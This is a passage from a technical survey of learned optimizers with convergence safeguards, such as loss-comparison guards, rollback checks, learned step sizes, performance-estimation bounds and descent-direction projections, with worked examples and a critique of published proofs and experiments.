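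Comparing losses after every step can reject a step that would lead to a lower loss later, though. Suppose a learned rule first moves outward from 8 to 12, works out the curvature from the gradients at both points, and then jumps to 0 on its second step. The guard compares the loss of 72 at 12 with the fallback's loss of 8 and rejects the first step. Real learned optimizers may do something similar. Vítků and colleagues describe the initial rise in their LSTM optimizer's loss as a form of triangulation of the loss landscape.

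The guard can also accept a step that makes the whole run slower than the fallback alone, even though each step lowers the loss at least as much as the fallback step from the same point would. Take f(x, y) = x²/2 + 0.01·y²/2, which is steep in x and very shallow in y, and start from (8, 8). The fallback with step size 0.5 moves to (4, 7.96), where the loss is about 8.32. A learned step to (0, 40) has a loss of 8, so the guard accepts it. All the remaining error is now in the shallow direction, where gradient descent is slow. Ten further fallback steps bring the loss to 7.24, whereas eleven fallback steps from the start would have brought it to 0.29.

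### Ten steps on mini-batches

To work with mini-batches, small random samples of the data, Vítků and colleagues compare short runs instead of single steps:

1. Make two copies of the network at its current parameters.
2. Train one copy with the learned optimizer and the other with SGD (stochastic gradient descent, the mini-batch form of gradient descent) for n_t steps on the same mini-batches.
3. Average each copy's loss over n_c fresh mini-batches.
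4. Keep the copy with the lower average and go back to line 1.

n_t and n_c were both 10 in all the published experiments. Ten steps give the learned optimizer time to recover from an initial rise in the loss, and averaging over ten batches reduces the noise in the comparison. Without the averaging, the guard switched back and forth when it shouldn't have, and training became very unstable.

The paper's claim that this guard takes less computation than the residual guard holds best for the one-step version, which computes two losses and one gradient shared by both candidates. The residual guard needs a second gradient, which it can compute only after the proposal. In the mini-batch version, however, the two copies differ after the first step, so each then needs its own gradients. Ten steps take 19 gradient and 20 loss evaluations, compared with 10 gradients for the learned optimizer alone.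 If a gradient takes about as much computation as three loss evaluations, a common rule of thumb for neural networks, the guarded run takes about 2.6 times as much computation as the unguarded one. The residual guard, with two gradients per step, takes about twice as much. The loss guard's remaining advantage is that its two copies can train in parallel.

The loss guard is also easier to configure. It has two settings, n_t and n_c, while the residual guard requires choosing among five rules for its reference value, most of which have their own settings.

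### The convergence rate and a misprinted constant

Suppose f is L-smooth and μ-strongly convex, and let E(x) = f(x) − f(x*) be the excess loss over the minimum. The fallback is gradient descent with step size a/L, where a is between 0 and 2. The proof combines three inequalities.

The first comes from L-smoothness, which limits how far a function can rise above its tangent:

f(y) ≤ f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), y − x⟩ + (L/2)‖y − x‖²

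Inserting the fallback step for y gives

f(zₖ) ≤ f(xₖ) − (a/L)(1 − a/2)‖∇f(xₖ)‖²

The second is the guard's test, which accepts yₖ only if f(yₖ) < f(zₖ), so f(xₖ₊₁) satisfies the same bound whichever step the method takes.

The third links the gradient to the excess loss:

‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ 2μE(x)

This is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality, or PL for short. Garrigos and Gower (2023), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, derive it from strong convexity by completing a square. Together, the three inequalities give

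E(xₖ₊₁) ≤ [1 − (2μa/L)(1 − a/2)]·E(xₖ)

The excess loss therefore shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step. For a = 1 the factor is 1 − μ/L, the same factor that the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives for the squared distance to the solution under gradient descent alone. On x²/2 with the fallback step size of 0.5, the formula gives 0.25, which matches the losses of 32, 8 and 2 at x = 8, 4 and 2.

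The paper's appendix gives a different factor, 1 − (a/(2μL))(1 − a/2), which wrongly puts μ in the denominator. The appendix states the PL inequality correctly, as E(x) ≤ ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2μ), and substituting it into the first bound gives 2μ, not 1/(2μ). When μ is below 1/2, the printed factor overstates how much the loss must fall. For 0.1·x²/2 with a = 0.01, it implies that one fallback step roughly halves the loss, but the step only moves x to 0.99x, which lowers the loss by 2%. The same error led Vítků and colleagues to require a step size below 2μ as well as below 2/L. The corrected proof needs only the 2/L condition, so their convergence theorem for gradient descent is true and slightly more general than they stated.

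For SGD, the step sizes must also shrink over time to suppress the noise in the gradients. With the constant corrected, step sizes of 2/(μ(i + i₀)) at step i, for a large enough i₀, make the expected excess loss fall in proportion to 1/(i + i₀). In the experiments, the step size eventually fell faster, like 1/i^1.5. Vítků and colleagues justify this by stating that any power between 0 and 2 preserves the guarantee, but powers above 1 do not, because the step sizes then add up to a finite total and SGD can stop short of the minimum. In their TinyImagenet experiment, the total is about 1,000. With that total, gradient descent would retain about 37% of its initial error in a direction with curvature 0.001, however long it ran.

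The proof's first inequality also requires every fallback step to lower the loss. Some convergent methods don't do this, so the guarantee doesn't extend to every provably convergent optimizer, although Vítků and colleagues write that it does. For example, a fallback on x²/2 that alternates between moving to 1.5x and moving to x/6 converges by itself, because every two steps divide x by 4. But suppose it is paired with a learned rule that never moves, and is restarted whenever its step is rejected. The guard then always compares x with 1.5x and keeps x, which has the lower loss, so the optimizer never leaves its starting point. Momentum methods can also raise the loss temporarily, so they would need a separate proof.

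### Without convexity

The proof uses strong convexity only to obtain the PL inequality, which some non-convex functions also satisfy. Polyak and Łojasiewicz each published the condition in 1963. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, gave it its current name and showed that it is weaker than the main conditions previously used to prove linear rates without strong convexity. One of their examples is the non-convex function x² + 3sin²(x). The loss guard converges at the rate above on this function, provided that f is L-smooth and the step size stays within the limit set by L.

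In a footnote to their theorem, Vítků and colleagues also claim that the method converges to a local minimum in the non-convex case. Their argument does not show this. Without the PL inequality, it shows only that each step lowers the loss by at least (a/L)(1 − a/2)‖∇f(xₖ)‖². If f is bounded below, these decreases have a finite sum, so the gradients tend to zero. For a = 1, the smallest squared gradient norm among the first K points is at most 2L(f(x₀) − inf f)/K. The method therefore approaches stationarity, but a stationary point may be a saddle.

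For example, f(x, y) = x²/2 + cos y is L-smooth with L = 1. From (8, 0), gradient descent with step size 0.5 halves x at every step and leaves y at 0, because the gradient in that direction is zero. It converges to the saddle point (0, 0), where the loss is 1, although the minima at (0, π) and (0, −π) have a loss of −1. A learned rule that also ignores coordinates with zero gradient would not escape either. Plain gradient descent from a random starting point almost never converges to such a saddle, but the proofs assume one fixed, smooth update map, so they don't cover a method that switches between two rules.

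### Tests on small networks

Vítků and colleagues meta-trained their LSTM optimizer on MNIST digits, using a network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons. They then froze the optimizer's weights, ran it for far more than the 100 steps used in meta-training, and changed the data, the network or both. The fallback was SGD without momentum. Circles and Spirals are small two-dimensional classification problems, and the TinyImagenet test used 50 of the dataset's 200 classes. Each result comes from five runs.

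| Data | Network | Learned optimizer alone | Residual guard | Loss guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | as in meta-training | fast, diverges after about 1,000 steps | stable, but loses much of the early speed | fast, then keeps improving |
| Circles | as in meta-training | fast, diverges later | stable, slower start | fast, but loss climbs after 20,000 steps |
| Spirals | as in meta-training | fast | slower | fast, and best of the three after 50,000 steps |
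| MNIST | 3-layer convolutional | diverges quickly | diverges | close to SGD |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional | diverges quickly | diverges quickly | uses SGD from the start |
| TinyImagenet | 5-layer convolutional | diverges | numerical overflow | almost identical to SGD |

The Spirals result best supports switching. SGD alone got stuck at a poor solution, the learned optimizer got past it, and the combination eventually did better than either. On the convolutional networks, the learned optimizer didn't improve the guarded run, but the guard prevented it from ruining the run.

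The residual guard's failures there are consistent with the theorem by Heaton and colleagues, which covers only convex problems. Vítků and colleagues nevertheless remark that the guard "is guaranteed to converge asymptotically" despite its poor performance. The failures likely occur because a small gradient no longer means a low loss. For example, the function x²/(1 + x²) has its minimum at 0 and flattens out far from it. A step from x = 1 to x = 10 makes the gradient about 255 times smaller, so a residual guard could easily accept it, but the loss guard would reject it because the loss rises from 0.5 to 0.99. Poor tuning could also explain the failures, although no settings tried in a grid search worked for the residual guard on the convolutional MNIST network.

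A second set of tests used another LSTM optimizer, meta-trained on a convolutional network and CIFAR-10. It generalized well to the small fully connected network and remained stable there for about 100,000 steps, although its meta-training runs lasted only 600 steps. The loss guard again escaped the poor solution on Spirals, where both SGD and the residual guard became stuck. But on a convolutional network with MNIST data, the loss guard diverged significantly after about 100,000 steps, while the residual guard kept the learned optimizer from diverging. So the paper's conclusion that the loss guard did at least as well as both of its parts at all times and in all cases is too strong.

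Adam often overtook the loss-guarded method in the long run. Vítků and colleagues attribute this to their weak fallback, plain SGD. On Spirals, the method did considerably better with Adam as the fallback, but the convergence proof does not cover that version because Adam's steps need not lower the loss.

### Noise in the comparison

The late divergence comes from the guard's test. The proof for SGD allows noisy gradients but assumes the guard compares the two losses exactly, whereas in the experiments it compared estimates from ten batches. Late in training, the guard began switching frequently between the two optimizers, as expected if it were choosing almost at random.

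Ten batches stop being enough when the difference between the two copies' losses is small compared with the noise between batches. Let Δ be the true difference, and s the standard deviation of the measured difference from one batch to the next. Averaging over n_c batches leaves a typical error of s/√n_c. If Δ is a tenth of s and the noise is roughly normal, a comparison on ten batches selects the wrong copy 38% of the time, while one on 2,000 batches does so about four times in a million. The problem gets worse near a minimum, where Δ shrinks with the square of the distances involved but s shrinks only in proportion to them, because the gradients of individual batches do not vanish at the minimum of their average. When the ratio of Δ to s falls tenfold, the guard needs a hundred times as many batches to be equally reliable.

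A wrong choice does little harm when Δ is small. Under the same assumption of normal noise, the noisy test raises the expected loss above the fallback's by at most 0.17·s/√n_c per comparison, so the method still improves on average as long as ten fallback steps reduce the loss by more than this. But the fallback's step size decays during training, and so does the reduction it achieves. Once that reduction falls below the bound, repeated wrong choices can push the loss back up, which fits the slow climbs in the experiments.

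After publication, Vítků and colleagues added a section testing whether larger values of n_t and n_c would remove the instability. On Circles, raising both from 10 to 2,000 removed it. For two runs with the second optimizer, n_t = 5,000 and n_c = 2,000 also removed it. They did not repeat the test on the convolutional MNIST network, where the divergence was worst.

With longer comparisons, the guard can switch only once every few thousand steps, so an optimizer that is excellent for 1,000 steps and then diverges may lose the whole comparison, along with the benefit of its fast start. The team suggested a better version that would start with short comparisons and lengthen them only when the two estimated losses become too close to tell apart, but their published experiments do not include it.

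### What the proofs cover in neural network training

Even if the losses were compared exactly, these theorems would still be far from covering the training of a real network. As with the residual guard, the guarantee no longer holds if the fallback step size is too large. In some early runs, Vítků and colleagues set SGD's learning rate too high, and training exploded when the guard fell back to SGD.

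The PL inequality cannot hold globally for standard neural network losses, because it implies that every stationary point is a global minimum, and these losses have other stationary points. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026) state this limitation in *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper*, a retrospective on their earlier work. They also list results showing that local versions can hold, originally for very wide networks and later under weaker assumptions. A guard would have trouble using these results, because a learned step can jump out of the region where the inequality holds and still have a lower loss than the fallback step.

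Even where PL holds, μ may be tiny. The retrospective recounts Francis Bach's objection that the resulting rate can be slower, over any reasonable number of steps, than the ordinary rate for convex functions. For example, if μ/L is one in a million, the guaranteed rate with a = 1 takes about 693,000 steps to halve the excess loss.

The noise assumptions can fail too. The 2016 paper by Karimi and colleagues assumed a bound on the average squared size of the stochastic gradients, which contradicts PL on an unbounded domain because gradients grow without limit under PL. The proof by Vítků and colleagues instead assumes a bound on the variance of these gradients around the true gradient, which avoids the contradiction. But this assumption also fails in simple cases such as least-squares regression, where the gradients of different examples generally spread farther apart as the parameters move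 away from the solution.

The most serious mismatch concerns the step size η. On a quadratic, gradient descent with step size η is stable only up to a curvature of 2/η. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured the sharpness, the largest curvature in any direction at the current point, while training networks by gradient descent on all the training data at once. The sharpness tended to rise until it reached 2/η and then hovered just above that value. The loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. They named this regime the edge of stability.

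The first inequality in the proof does not guarantee a decrease there, and step sizes small enough to restore it are impractical. When Cohen and colleagues trained an image network called VGG on CIFAR-10 with infinitesimally small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying below the stability limit throughout would require a step size under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, the network finished training in 329 steps. They also tried setting η to one over the current sharpness, which lowers the loss at every step, but this did much worse than a fixed step size that often raised the loss.

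The loss guard may therefore reject the fallback step when that step is making useful progress. Whenever SGD's loss rises temporarily, a learned rule that barely moves will win the comparison, as in the example with the rule that never moves.

*Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behavior in language models with up to 787 million parameters. All the training runs tested had negative curvature, which rules out strong convexity. The edge of stability was common, but it disappeared when the batches were small or when the learning rate became small enough, for example after its scheduled decay. The descent argument may therefore become more relevant near the end of training, which is also when noise makes the guard's test least reliable.

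Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, raised the learning rate partway through training language models with 22 and 130 million parameters, using a version of the Muon optimizer without momentum. The loss could rise at first and still end lower on validation data by the end of the schedule. A guard that compared the two settings over ten steps would have rejected the better one, because of the same short-horizon bias that affects meta-training.

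### Rolling back, pausing and stopping

Two papers from 2026 apply step checks to updates that do not come from a learned optimizer. Each relaxes the comparison with a fallback step in a different way.

The method in *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (Barak Or, 2026) is designed only to catch disastrous updates. It evaluates each proposed update on a fixed set of 16 examples, called the probe, and compares the probe loss with a moving average from earlier accepted updates. If the loss exceeds the average by more than a tolerance ε, the method discards the update and restores the last accepted state, including the optimizer's internal memory, such as momentum, through which a bad update could otherwise affect later steps.

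This check doesn't require the probe loss to fall. Or proves that the probe loss after t steps is at most its initial value plus tε, so a run may get slightly worse at every step. The moving average gives a tighter limit. If each new measurement has weight α in the average, the average can rise by at most αε per accepted step, so the probe loss after t steps is at most its initial value plus ε(1 + α(t − 1)), a limit that still grows without bound. Or makes no convergence claim, and the method could not support one because it has no fallback step. If an optimizer kept proposing bad updates, the method would reject them all and the network's weights would not change.

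The experiments trained an image network (ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10) and a small text model for 250 steps each, with 20 random seeds. At step 120, Or multiplied the gradients by 300 for ten steps. Loss rose much less and recovered faster in the runs with rollback, and the method rarely intervened outside those ten steps. This shows that a check that takes little compute can catch a very large injected failure. The slow divergence of a learned optimizer is harder to catch, since each step may stay within the tolerance.

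*Skip What You Can Predict* (Swapnil, Saha and colleagues, 2026) presents PrePO, a method that guards an extrapolated step. PrePO speeds up reinforcement learning in which a language model is rewarded for answers that a program can verify. It makes two trial updates on a batch, predicts where several more would lead, moves part of the way there, and takes one real optimizer step from that point. The guard monitors the model's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible next words. If entropy drops sharply, PrePO falls back to the ordinary optimizer without extrapolation.

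They compared three policies on a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained for 300 steps with Muon.

| Policy after a sharp drop in entropy | Mean score on six mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Keep extrapolating | 31.07 |
| Use the fallback for one step, then resume | 37.70 |
| Use the fallback for the rest of training | 38.88 |

Having a fallback clearly mattered, but it is less certain that the permanent version is better than the temporary one. The temporary version scored higher on two of the six benchmarks, and a single problem on one of the 30-problem tests moves the mean by 0.56 points. Still, the temporary guard triggered more than 130 times in 300 steps, and Swapnil and colleagues argue that this switching disturbed the optimizer's running averages. Their convergence theorems assume a fixed extrapolation setting. They extend the AdamW theorem to allow a single switch,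 which adds a constant to the bound. Each further switch would presumably add another constant.

For a learned optimizer, switching permanently to the fallback would also prevent errors from noisy loss comparisons late in training, because the comparisons would stop. From then on, the run would have whatever guarantee the fallback has from an arbitrary starting point, even if the fallback does not lower the loss at every step. But on Spirals, the loss guard did better after 50,000 steps than either the learned optimizer or the fallback alone by continuing to alternate between them. A permanent switch at the first sign of trouble could have lost that gain.

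## Restricting the learned part to safe directions, sizes and settings

Some designs limit in advance what the learned part may do, instead of using a guard to check each step after the optimizer proposes it. The limits are chosen so that the convergence proof of a hand-designed algorithm still applies. The most restrictive designs learn only that algorithm's starting point. Others tune its settings, and the least restrictive let a network alter every step within certain bounds. Most of these designs target families of similar convex problems, such as those a robot's controller solves many times per second.

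### Learning only the starting point

Gradient descent with a suitable fixed step size converges on a convex L-smooth function from any starting point, so a network can choose that point without invalidating the proof. In a learned warm start, the network predicts a new problem's solution from its data, and an unmodified solver starts from that prediction. Sambharya, Bok and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Acceleration Algorithms for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization with Certified Robustness* that such methods inherit the solver's worst-case guarantee. But the guaranteed error depends on the distance from the predicted point to the solution, so a bad prediction can lengthen the run.

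A good prediction lets the solver start closer to the minimum, but it does not make the solver converge faster afterwards. For example, if the fallback halves the distance to the minimum of x²/2 at every step, starting 100 times closer takes about seven fewer steps, whether the user wants two correct digits or twelve.

Sambharya and Stellato (2024), in *Learning Algorithm Hyperparameters for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization*, compared warm starts with their method, which learns step sizes. One family of problems involved fitting a logistic regression to 200 images to tell two handwritten digits apart. The table shows how many iterations it took to reduce the excess loss, averaged over 1,000 test problems, to a given level. Nesterov's method is the standard accelerated form of gradient descent.

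| Excess loss | Gradient descent | Learned warm start | Nesterov's method | Learned step sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37 | 0 | 13 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 780 | 167 | 62 | 15 |
| 0.001 | 7,738 | 4,084 | 283 | 28 |
| 0.0001 | 54,506 | 32,450 | 1,083 | 40 |

The warm start came from a network with 79 million weights, trained on 10,000 problems. It met the loosest requirement immediately, but at the strictest one it saved only 40% of the iterations. A network trained on ten problems saved almost no iterations. On a relaxation of the max-cut problem from graph theory, warm starts trained on 10,000 problems raised the number of iterations from 679 to 820.

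### Learning the step sizes

The method in the last column of the table needed only 101 learned numbers and ten solved training problems. Each of the first 100 iterations has its own step size, which is the same for every problem in the family. All later iterations share one step size, which training keeps between 0 and 2/L.

The convergence proof covers only the constant phase, in which gradient descent converges from wherever the learned steps end. For the proof, the learned steps only determine the starting point of that phase, so they can have any size. In the logistic regression experiment, many were orders of magnitude above 2/L.

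Such long steps can work because other steps can remove the errors they cause in steep directions. For example, in a bowl with curvature 1 in one direction and 0.1 in the other, the classical limit 2/L is 2. A step of size s multiplies the error in a direction with curvature h by 1 − sh, so a step of size 1 removes the error in the steep direction and a step of size 10 removes it in the shallow one. Together they reach the minimum exactly, although 10 is five times the classical limit.

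The order of the two steps affects the loss between them but not the final result. Starting from (8, 8), the short step lowers the loss from 35.2 to 2.6, and the long step then lowers it to zero. If the long step comes first, the loss rises to 2,592 before falling to zero. A guard that compared losses after every step would reject that long first step and lose its benefit.

Sambharya and Stellato found that step sizes work better when several are trained together. When they trained them one at a time, each to get as close to the solution as possible, the logistic regression problems took 2,330 iterations to reach the strictest level. Training ten at a time reduced this to 40. They also proved that on a quadratic, under mild conditions, the best sequence never uses the same step size twice.

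The gains over hand-designed methods depend on which method is used for comparison. On ridge regression, a quadratic problem, the learned steps reached an excess loss of 0.0001 in 21 iterations, while gradient descent took 1,039 and Nesterov's method took 76. But the conjugate gradient method, which dates from 1952 and needs no training, took 19. Learned settings also helped OSQP, a widely used solver for quadratic objectives with linear constraints. It took 26,048 iterations to remove blur from images with fixed settings and 53 with learned ones.

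Even if a method eventually converges, its learned phase can first move very far from the solution. Sambharya and Stellato therefore added a safeguard to two of their experiments. If the objective rises by a set factor in one iteration, the method rejects the update and uses the default step size for the rest of the run. The factor seems to have been ten, but the printed formula compares a point with itself, which is presumably a misprint. On a sparse regression task, the safeguard was triggered in 2 of 1,000 test problems.

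Those test problems came from the training distribution. When Sambharya and colleagues tripled the variance of the hidden vectors in a sparse coding task in the 2025 paper and ran the learned steps without a safeguard, the excess loss ended at least eight orders of magnitude above its starting value.

### Computing the worst case during training

Sambharya and colleagues prevent this by computing how badly a sequence of steps could perform on any function in a class, and penalizing bad sequences during training. Their method also learns momentum values. The guarantee has the form

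error after K steps ≤ γ·‖x₀ − x*‖²

where x* is a solution and the error is, for example, the excess loss. A smaller γ is a stronger guarantee.

For quadratics one can find such a bound by hand, for example over all bowls whose curvature in every direction lies between 0.1 and 1. The steps of size 1 and 10 multiply the error in a direction with curvature h by (1 − h)(1 − 10h). This factor is zero at both ends of the range but −2.025 at h = 0.55, so the sequence that solved the sample problem perfectly can double the distance to the solution on another problem in the class. The two steps with the best worst case have sizes of about 1.15 and 4.31. They reduce the distance to at most 0.503 times its starting value on every bowl in the class, even though the larger step is more than twice the classical limit, but they no longer solve the original problem in two steps.

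For general convex functions, the calculation uses the performance estimation problem, a technique that Drori and Teboulle introduced in 2014.

1. Fix the K step sizes and momentum values.
2. Look for the L-smooth convex function, and the starting point within distance 1 of a solution, that make the final error as large as possible.
3. A function has infinitely many values, but the algorithm only uses its gradients at the points it visits. So replace the function by its values fᵢ and gradients gᵢ at those points xᵢ and at the solution.
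4. Require that some L-smooth convex function could have produced them. This is the case exactly when every pair of points satisfies fᵢ ≥ fⱼ + ⟨gⱼ, xᵢ − xⱼ⟩ + ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖²/(2L).
5. These conditions are linear in the values fᵢ and in the inner products of the vectors. The search is therefore a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem for which solvers find the global maximum. That maximum is γ.

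The size of this program grows with K but does not depend on the number of variables in the original problem. During training, Sambharya and colleagues add the penalty

λ·(max{γ − γ_target, 0})²

to the average loss on ten sample problems, and differentiate through the semidefinite program to see how each step size affects γ. The penalty does not enforce the target exactly, so they compute γ once more for the finished rule. After the K learned steps, the standard method takes over, which also ensures convergence in the limit.

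The next table gives the iterations needed to reach an excess loss of 0.0001, with γ in brackets.

| Task | Nesterov's method | Learned, no penalty | Learned with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 484 (0.011) | 31 (∞) | 101 (0.219) |
| Sparse coding | 60 (0.010) | 22 (∞) | 29 (0.100) |
| Nonnegative least squares | 45 (3.06) | 18 (∞) | 36 (0.692) |

On the first two tasks, the learned rule is faster than Nesterov's method on typical problems, but its guarantee is ten or twenty times weaker. A looser target for logistic regression, with a final γ of 0.772, reduced the count to 39. On nonnegative least squares, the learned rule is faster and has a better guarantee. On the shifted sparse coding problems, where the unpenalized rules diverged, the penalized rule's error after 30 iterations was one-sixth that of Nesterov's method.

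These guarantees hold only for functions in the class. For logistic regression, the team set L to the largest value among the ten training problems, so a new problem with a larger L has no guarantee. Even within the class, γ may be pessimistic because it also covers functions that never occur in the application.

### Adjusting a solver while it runs

A fixed sequence of settings cannot respond to the problem at hand. Lin, Goulart and Furieri (2026), in *Learning Over-Relaxation Policies for ADMM with Convergence Guarantees*, train a small network that watches a solver's progress and changes one of its settings every ten iterations. The solver is OSQP, which is based on ADMM (the alternating direction method of multipliers), the splitting method that Heaton and colleagues trained in linearized form. An ADMM step has the form

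y → y + α(T(y) − y)

where T is an averaged operator and the relaxation parameter α, between 0 and 2, determines how far to move toward T(y) or past it. OSQP uses 1.6 by default. The network may choose any value from 1.25 to 1.95, either one for the whole problem or one for each constraint. ADMM's other main setting, the penalty parameter, is more expensive to change because OSQP must then factor a large matrix again.

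Lin and colleagues prove that the constraint violations tend to zero and the objective tends to its optimal value if the relative changes in both settings have a finite sum. With fixed settings, each step brings y closer to a solution in a norm that depends on those settings. Changing the settings changes the norm, which can increase the measured distance by a small factor. If the relative changes have a finite sum, the product of these factors stays bounded. To meet this condition, Lin and colleagues froze the network's choice of settings after 500 iterations.

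The freeze is unnecessary when the penalty is fixed and one α applies to all constraints. The norm then stays the same, and every step with α ≤ 1.95 reduces the squared distance to each fixed point by at least 0.025 times the squared step length. The Krasnosel'skii-Mann argument therefore applies however α varies within its range.

With a fixed penalty, the network cut iterations by 15–18% on five families of quadratic programs, and the version with a single α cut running time by 11–19%. The test problems were larger than the training problems, so this is decent evidence of generalization. But OSQP's own rule for adapting the penalty reduces iterations much more on some families. On control problems, it reduced the average from 1,331 iterations to 127, and adding the network saved less than one more. The time savings with an adaptive penalty were mixed, though one version halved the running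 time on sparse regression by reducing the number of matrix factorizations.

### Projecting onto descent directions

An energy-dissipating network sets the whole direction of each step, as long as that direction leads downhill. *Controlling Neural Networks via Energy Dissipation* (Moeller, Möllenhoff and Cremers, 2019) introduced these networks for reconstructing images from measurements. The energy E(u) is the function to minimize, typically the mismatch ½‖Au − f‖² between the measured data f and the data that the image u would produce. An ordinary network can output a clean image that contradicts the measurements. In one demonstration, a network trained on a scan of a walnut erased a white blob that the researchers had added to the test image, although the measurements clearly contained it.

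At each step the network receives the current image, the data and the gradient g = ∇E(u), and outputs a vector z. A final layer turns z into

d = z + max{ζ − ⟨z, n⟩, 0}·n, with n = g/‖g‖

and the method moves to u − τd. If z already has a component of at least ζ > 0 along the gradient, the layer leaves it unchanged. Otherwise it adds just enough of n to bring that component up to ζ. For n = (1, 0) and ζ = 0.1, the uphill proposal (−2, 3) becomes (0.1, 3).

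An optimizer can lower the loss at every step and still not converge to a stationary point. On x²/2, for example, the points 8, 6, 5, 4.5 and so on have steadily lower losses, but they approach 4, where the gradient is 4, because the steps shrink too quickly. In several dimensions, the same can happen if the step directions become closer and closer to perpendicular to the gradient, because the steps then run nearly along the contour lines.

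A line search prevents the first problem. It starts with τ = 1 and reduces τ by a fixed factor until

E(u − τd) ≤ E(u) − cτ⟨d, g⟩

for a constant c between 0 and 0.5. The lower limit ζ prevents the second problem if the network's outputs are bounded. Suppose that ‖g‖ kept returning above some ε > 0. Each of those steps would lower E by at least cτζε, and since E cannot fall forever, their values of τ would have to tend to zero. But the line search only shortens a step that has failed the test, and with bounded outputs and a gradient above ε, every sufficiently short step passes. So ‖g‖ tends to zero. This holds for any continuously differentiable E that grows without bound far from the origin, convex or not. Moeller and colleagues assume that the constrained output is continuous, which is impossible at an isolated minimum because n points in opposite directions on its two sides, but bounded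 outputs suffice.

To obtain a rate, they use a stricter pair of conditions:

⟨d, g⟩ ≥ ζ₁‖g‖² and ‖d‖ ≤ ζ₂‖g‖

The cosine of the angle between d and g is then at least q = ζ₁/ζ₂. If E is L-smooth and satisfies the PL inequality with constant μ, a suitable fixed step size multiplies the excess energy by at most 1 − q²μ/L per step. Allowing directions up to 45° from the gradient can therefore double the number of steps in the worst case. The experiment on enlarging images used ζ₁ = 25 and ζ₂ = 10,000, which allows angles up to 89.86°. With those values the rate theorem gives almost no information about speed, because it allows 160,000 times as many steps as gradient descent.

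Fifteen steps in the learned directions matched the measurements about as well as 75 steps of gradient descent. The images were slightly better than those of an unconstrained network, whose mismatch with the measurements was over 30 times larger on one standard test set. The team also trained a network to solve Sudoku by minimizing the distance to a set of convex constraints. It solved 52% of 50 easy puzzles in 100 steps, compared with 2% for gradient descent and 4% for an unconstrained network.

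The guarantee applies only to the energy. When many images fit the data equally well, the network still determines which one results, and the proof does not guarantee that this image is correct.

### Staying close to a gradient step

Banert, Rudzusika and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerated Forward-Backward Optimization using Deep Learning*, need no line search, because they limit how far the network may deviate from a gradient step. Their update for a convex L-smooth function is

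xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − (1/L)(∇f(xₙ) + Δₙ), with ‖Δₙ‖ ≤ αₙ‖∇f(xₙ)‖ and αₙ ≤ 1

The network chooses Δₙ freely within this ball. Inserting the update into the L-smoothness inequality gives

f(xₙ₊₁) ≤ f(xₙ) − (1/(2L))(‖∇f(xₙ)‖² − ‖Δₙ‖²)

so the loss never rises. If α is a constant below 1, the excess loss also tends to zero, in proportion to n^−(1−α) or faster. (The product in their theorem gives the slightly better exponent 1 − α².) Gradient descent's bound shrinks like 1/n, so in the worst case more freedom means slower convergence. The inequality itself does not require convexity, which means that with a constant α below 1 the gradients also tend to zero on a non-convex function that is bounded below.

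The limit can also exclude very good steps. Suppose the user knows only that L is at most 1, and the function is 0.4·x²/2, on which the learned step size of 2.5 reaches the minimum in one step. A gradient step of size 1 leads from x to 0.6x. With α = 0.9, the network can reach any point between 0.24x and 0.96x, which excludes the minimum at 0. It needs at least four steps to bring the distance to the minimum below 1% of its starting value, while gradient descent with step size 1 needs ten. The line search in energy-dissipating networks would accept the learned step.

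Sucker and Ochs (2024), in *A Generalization Result for Convergence in Learning-to-Optimize*, object that restrictions and guards in general make the learned algorithm easy to analyze but also push its performance toward that of hand-designed ones. The objection fits this example well. It is less convincing for learned step sizes, which cut the iterations from 54,506 to 40 and kept the convergence proof. Banert and colleagues also report that a related scheme, for objectives with nonsmooth terms, outperformed established accelerated solvers on an imaging problem.

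In 2022, Harrison and colleagues tried a looser version of the same idea for training neural networks. They added a hand-designed descent term to the output of a learned optimizer, and also changed its design and meta-training. Suppose that, on a quadratic, the learned part alone multiplies the error in a direction with curvature 1 by 1.01. Adding a gradient step of size 0.1 lowers the factor to 0.91, so the error shrinks instead of growing. But the same step makes an overshoot worse, turning a factor of −1.5 into −1.6, so the learned part also has to stay small. Their optimizer was more stable and generalized better than earlier ones. However, their stability analysis covers only a simplified quadratic model, and they proved no convergence theorem for the networks they trained.

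### Spending a limited budget of deviations

A deviation can be larger than the gradient step itself if the total length of all deviations is finite. Martin and Belgioioso (2026), in *Learning to accelerate Krasnosel'skii-Mann fixed-point iterations with guarantees*, use the update

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + λ(T(xₖ) − xₖ) + vₖ

where T is any nonexpansive operator with a fixed point, λ lies strictly between 0 and 1, and a network chooses vₖ. The method converges whenever the lengths ‖vₖ‖ have a finite sum. The argument resembles the one for the AAAI version of Safe-L2O, where the accepted learned steps have a finite total length. Here, though, the limit is built into the formula for vₖ, and no test is necessary:

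vₖ = m·ρᵏ·tanh(δₖ)

The LSTM's output δₖ can take any value, because tanh keeps every entry between −1 and 1, and the factor ρᵏ with ρ < 1 shrinks the perturbation over time. In one dimension with m = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the perturbations have a total length of at most 10. After 100 steps, the remaining perturbations can add up to less than 0.0003, so nearly all of the network's contribution has to come early.

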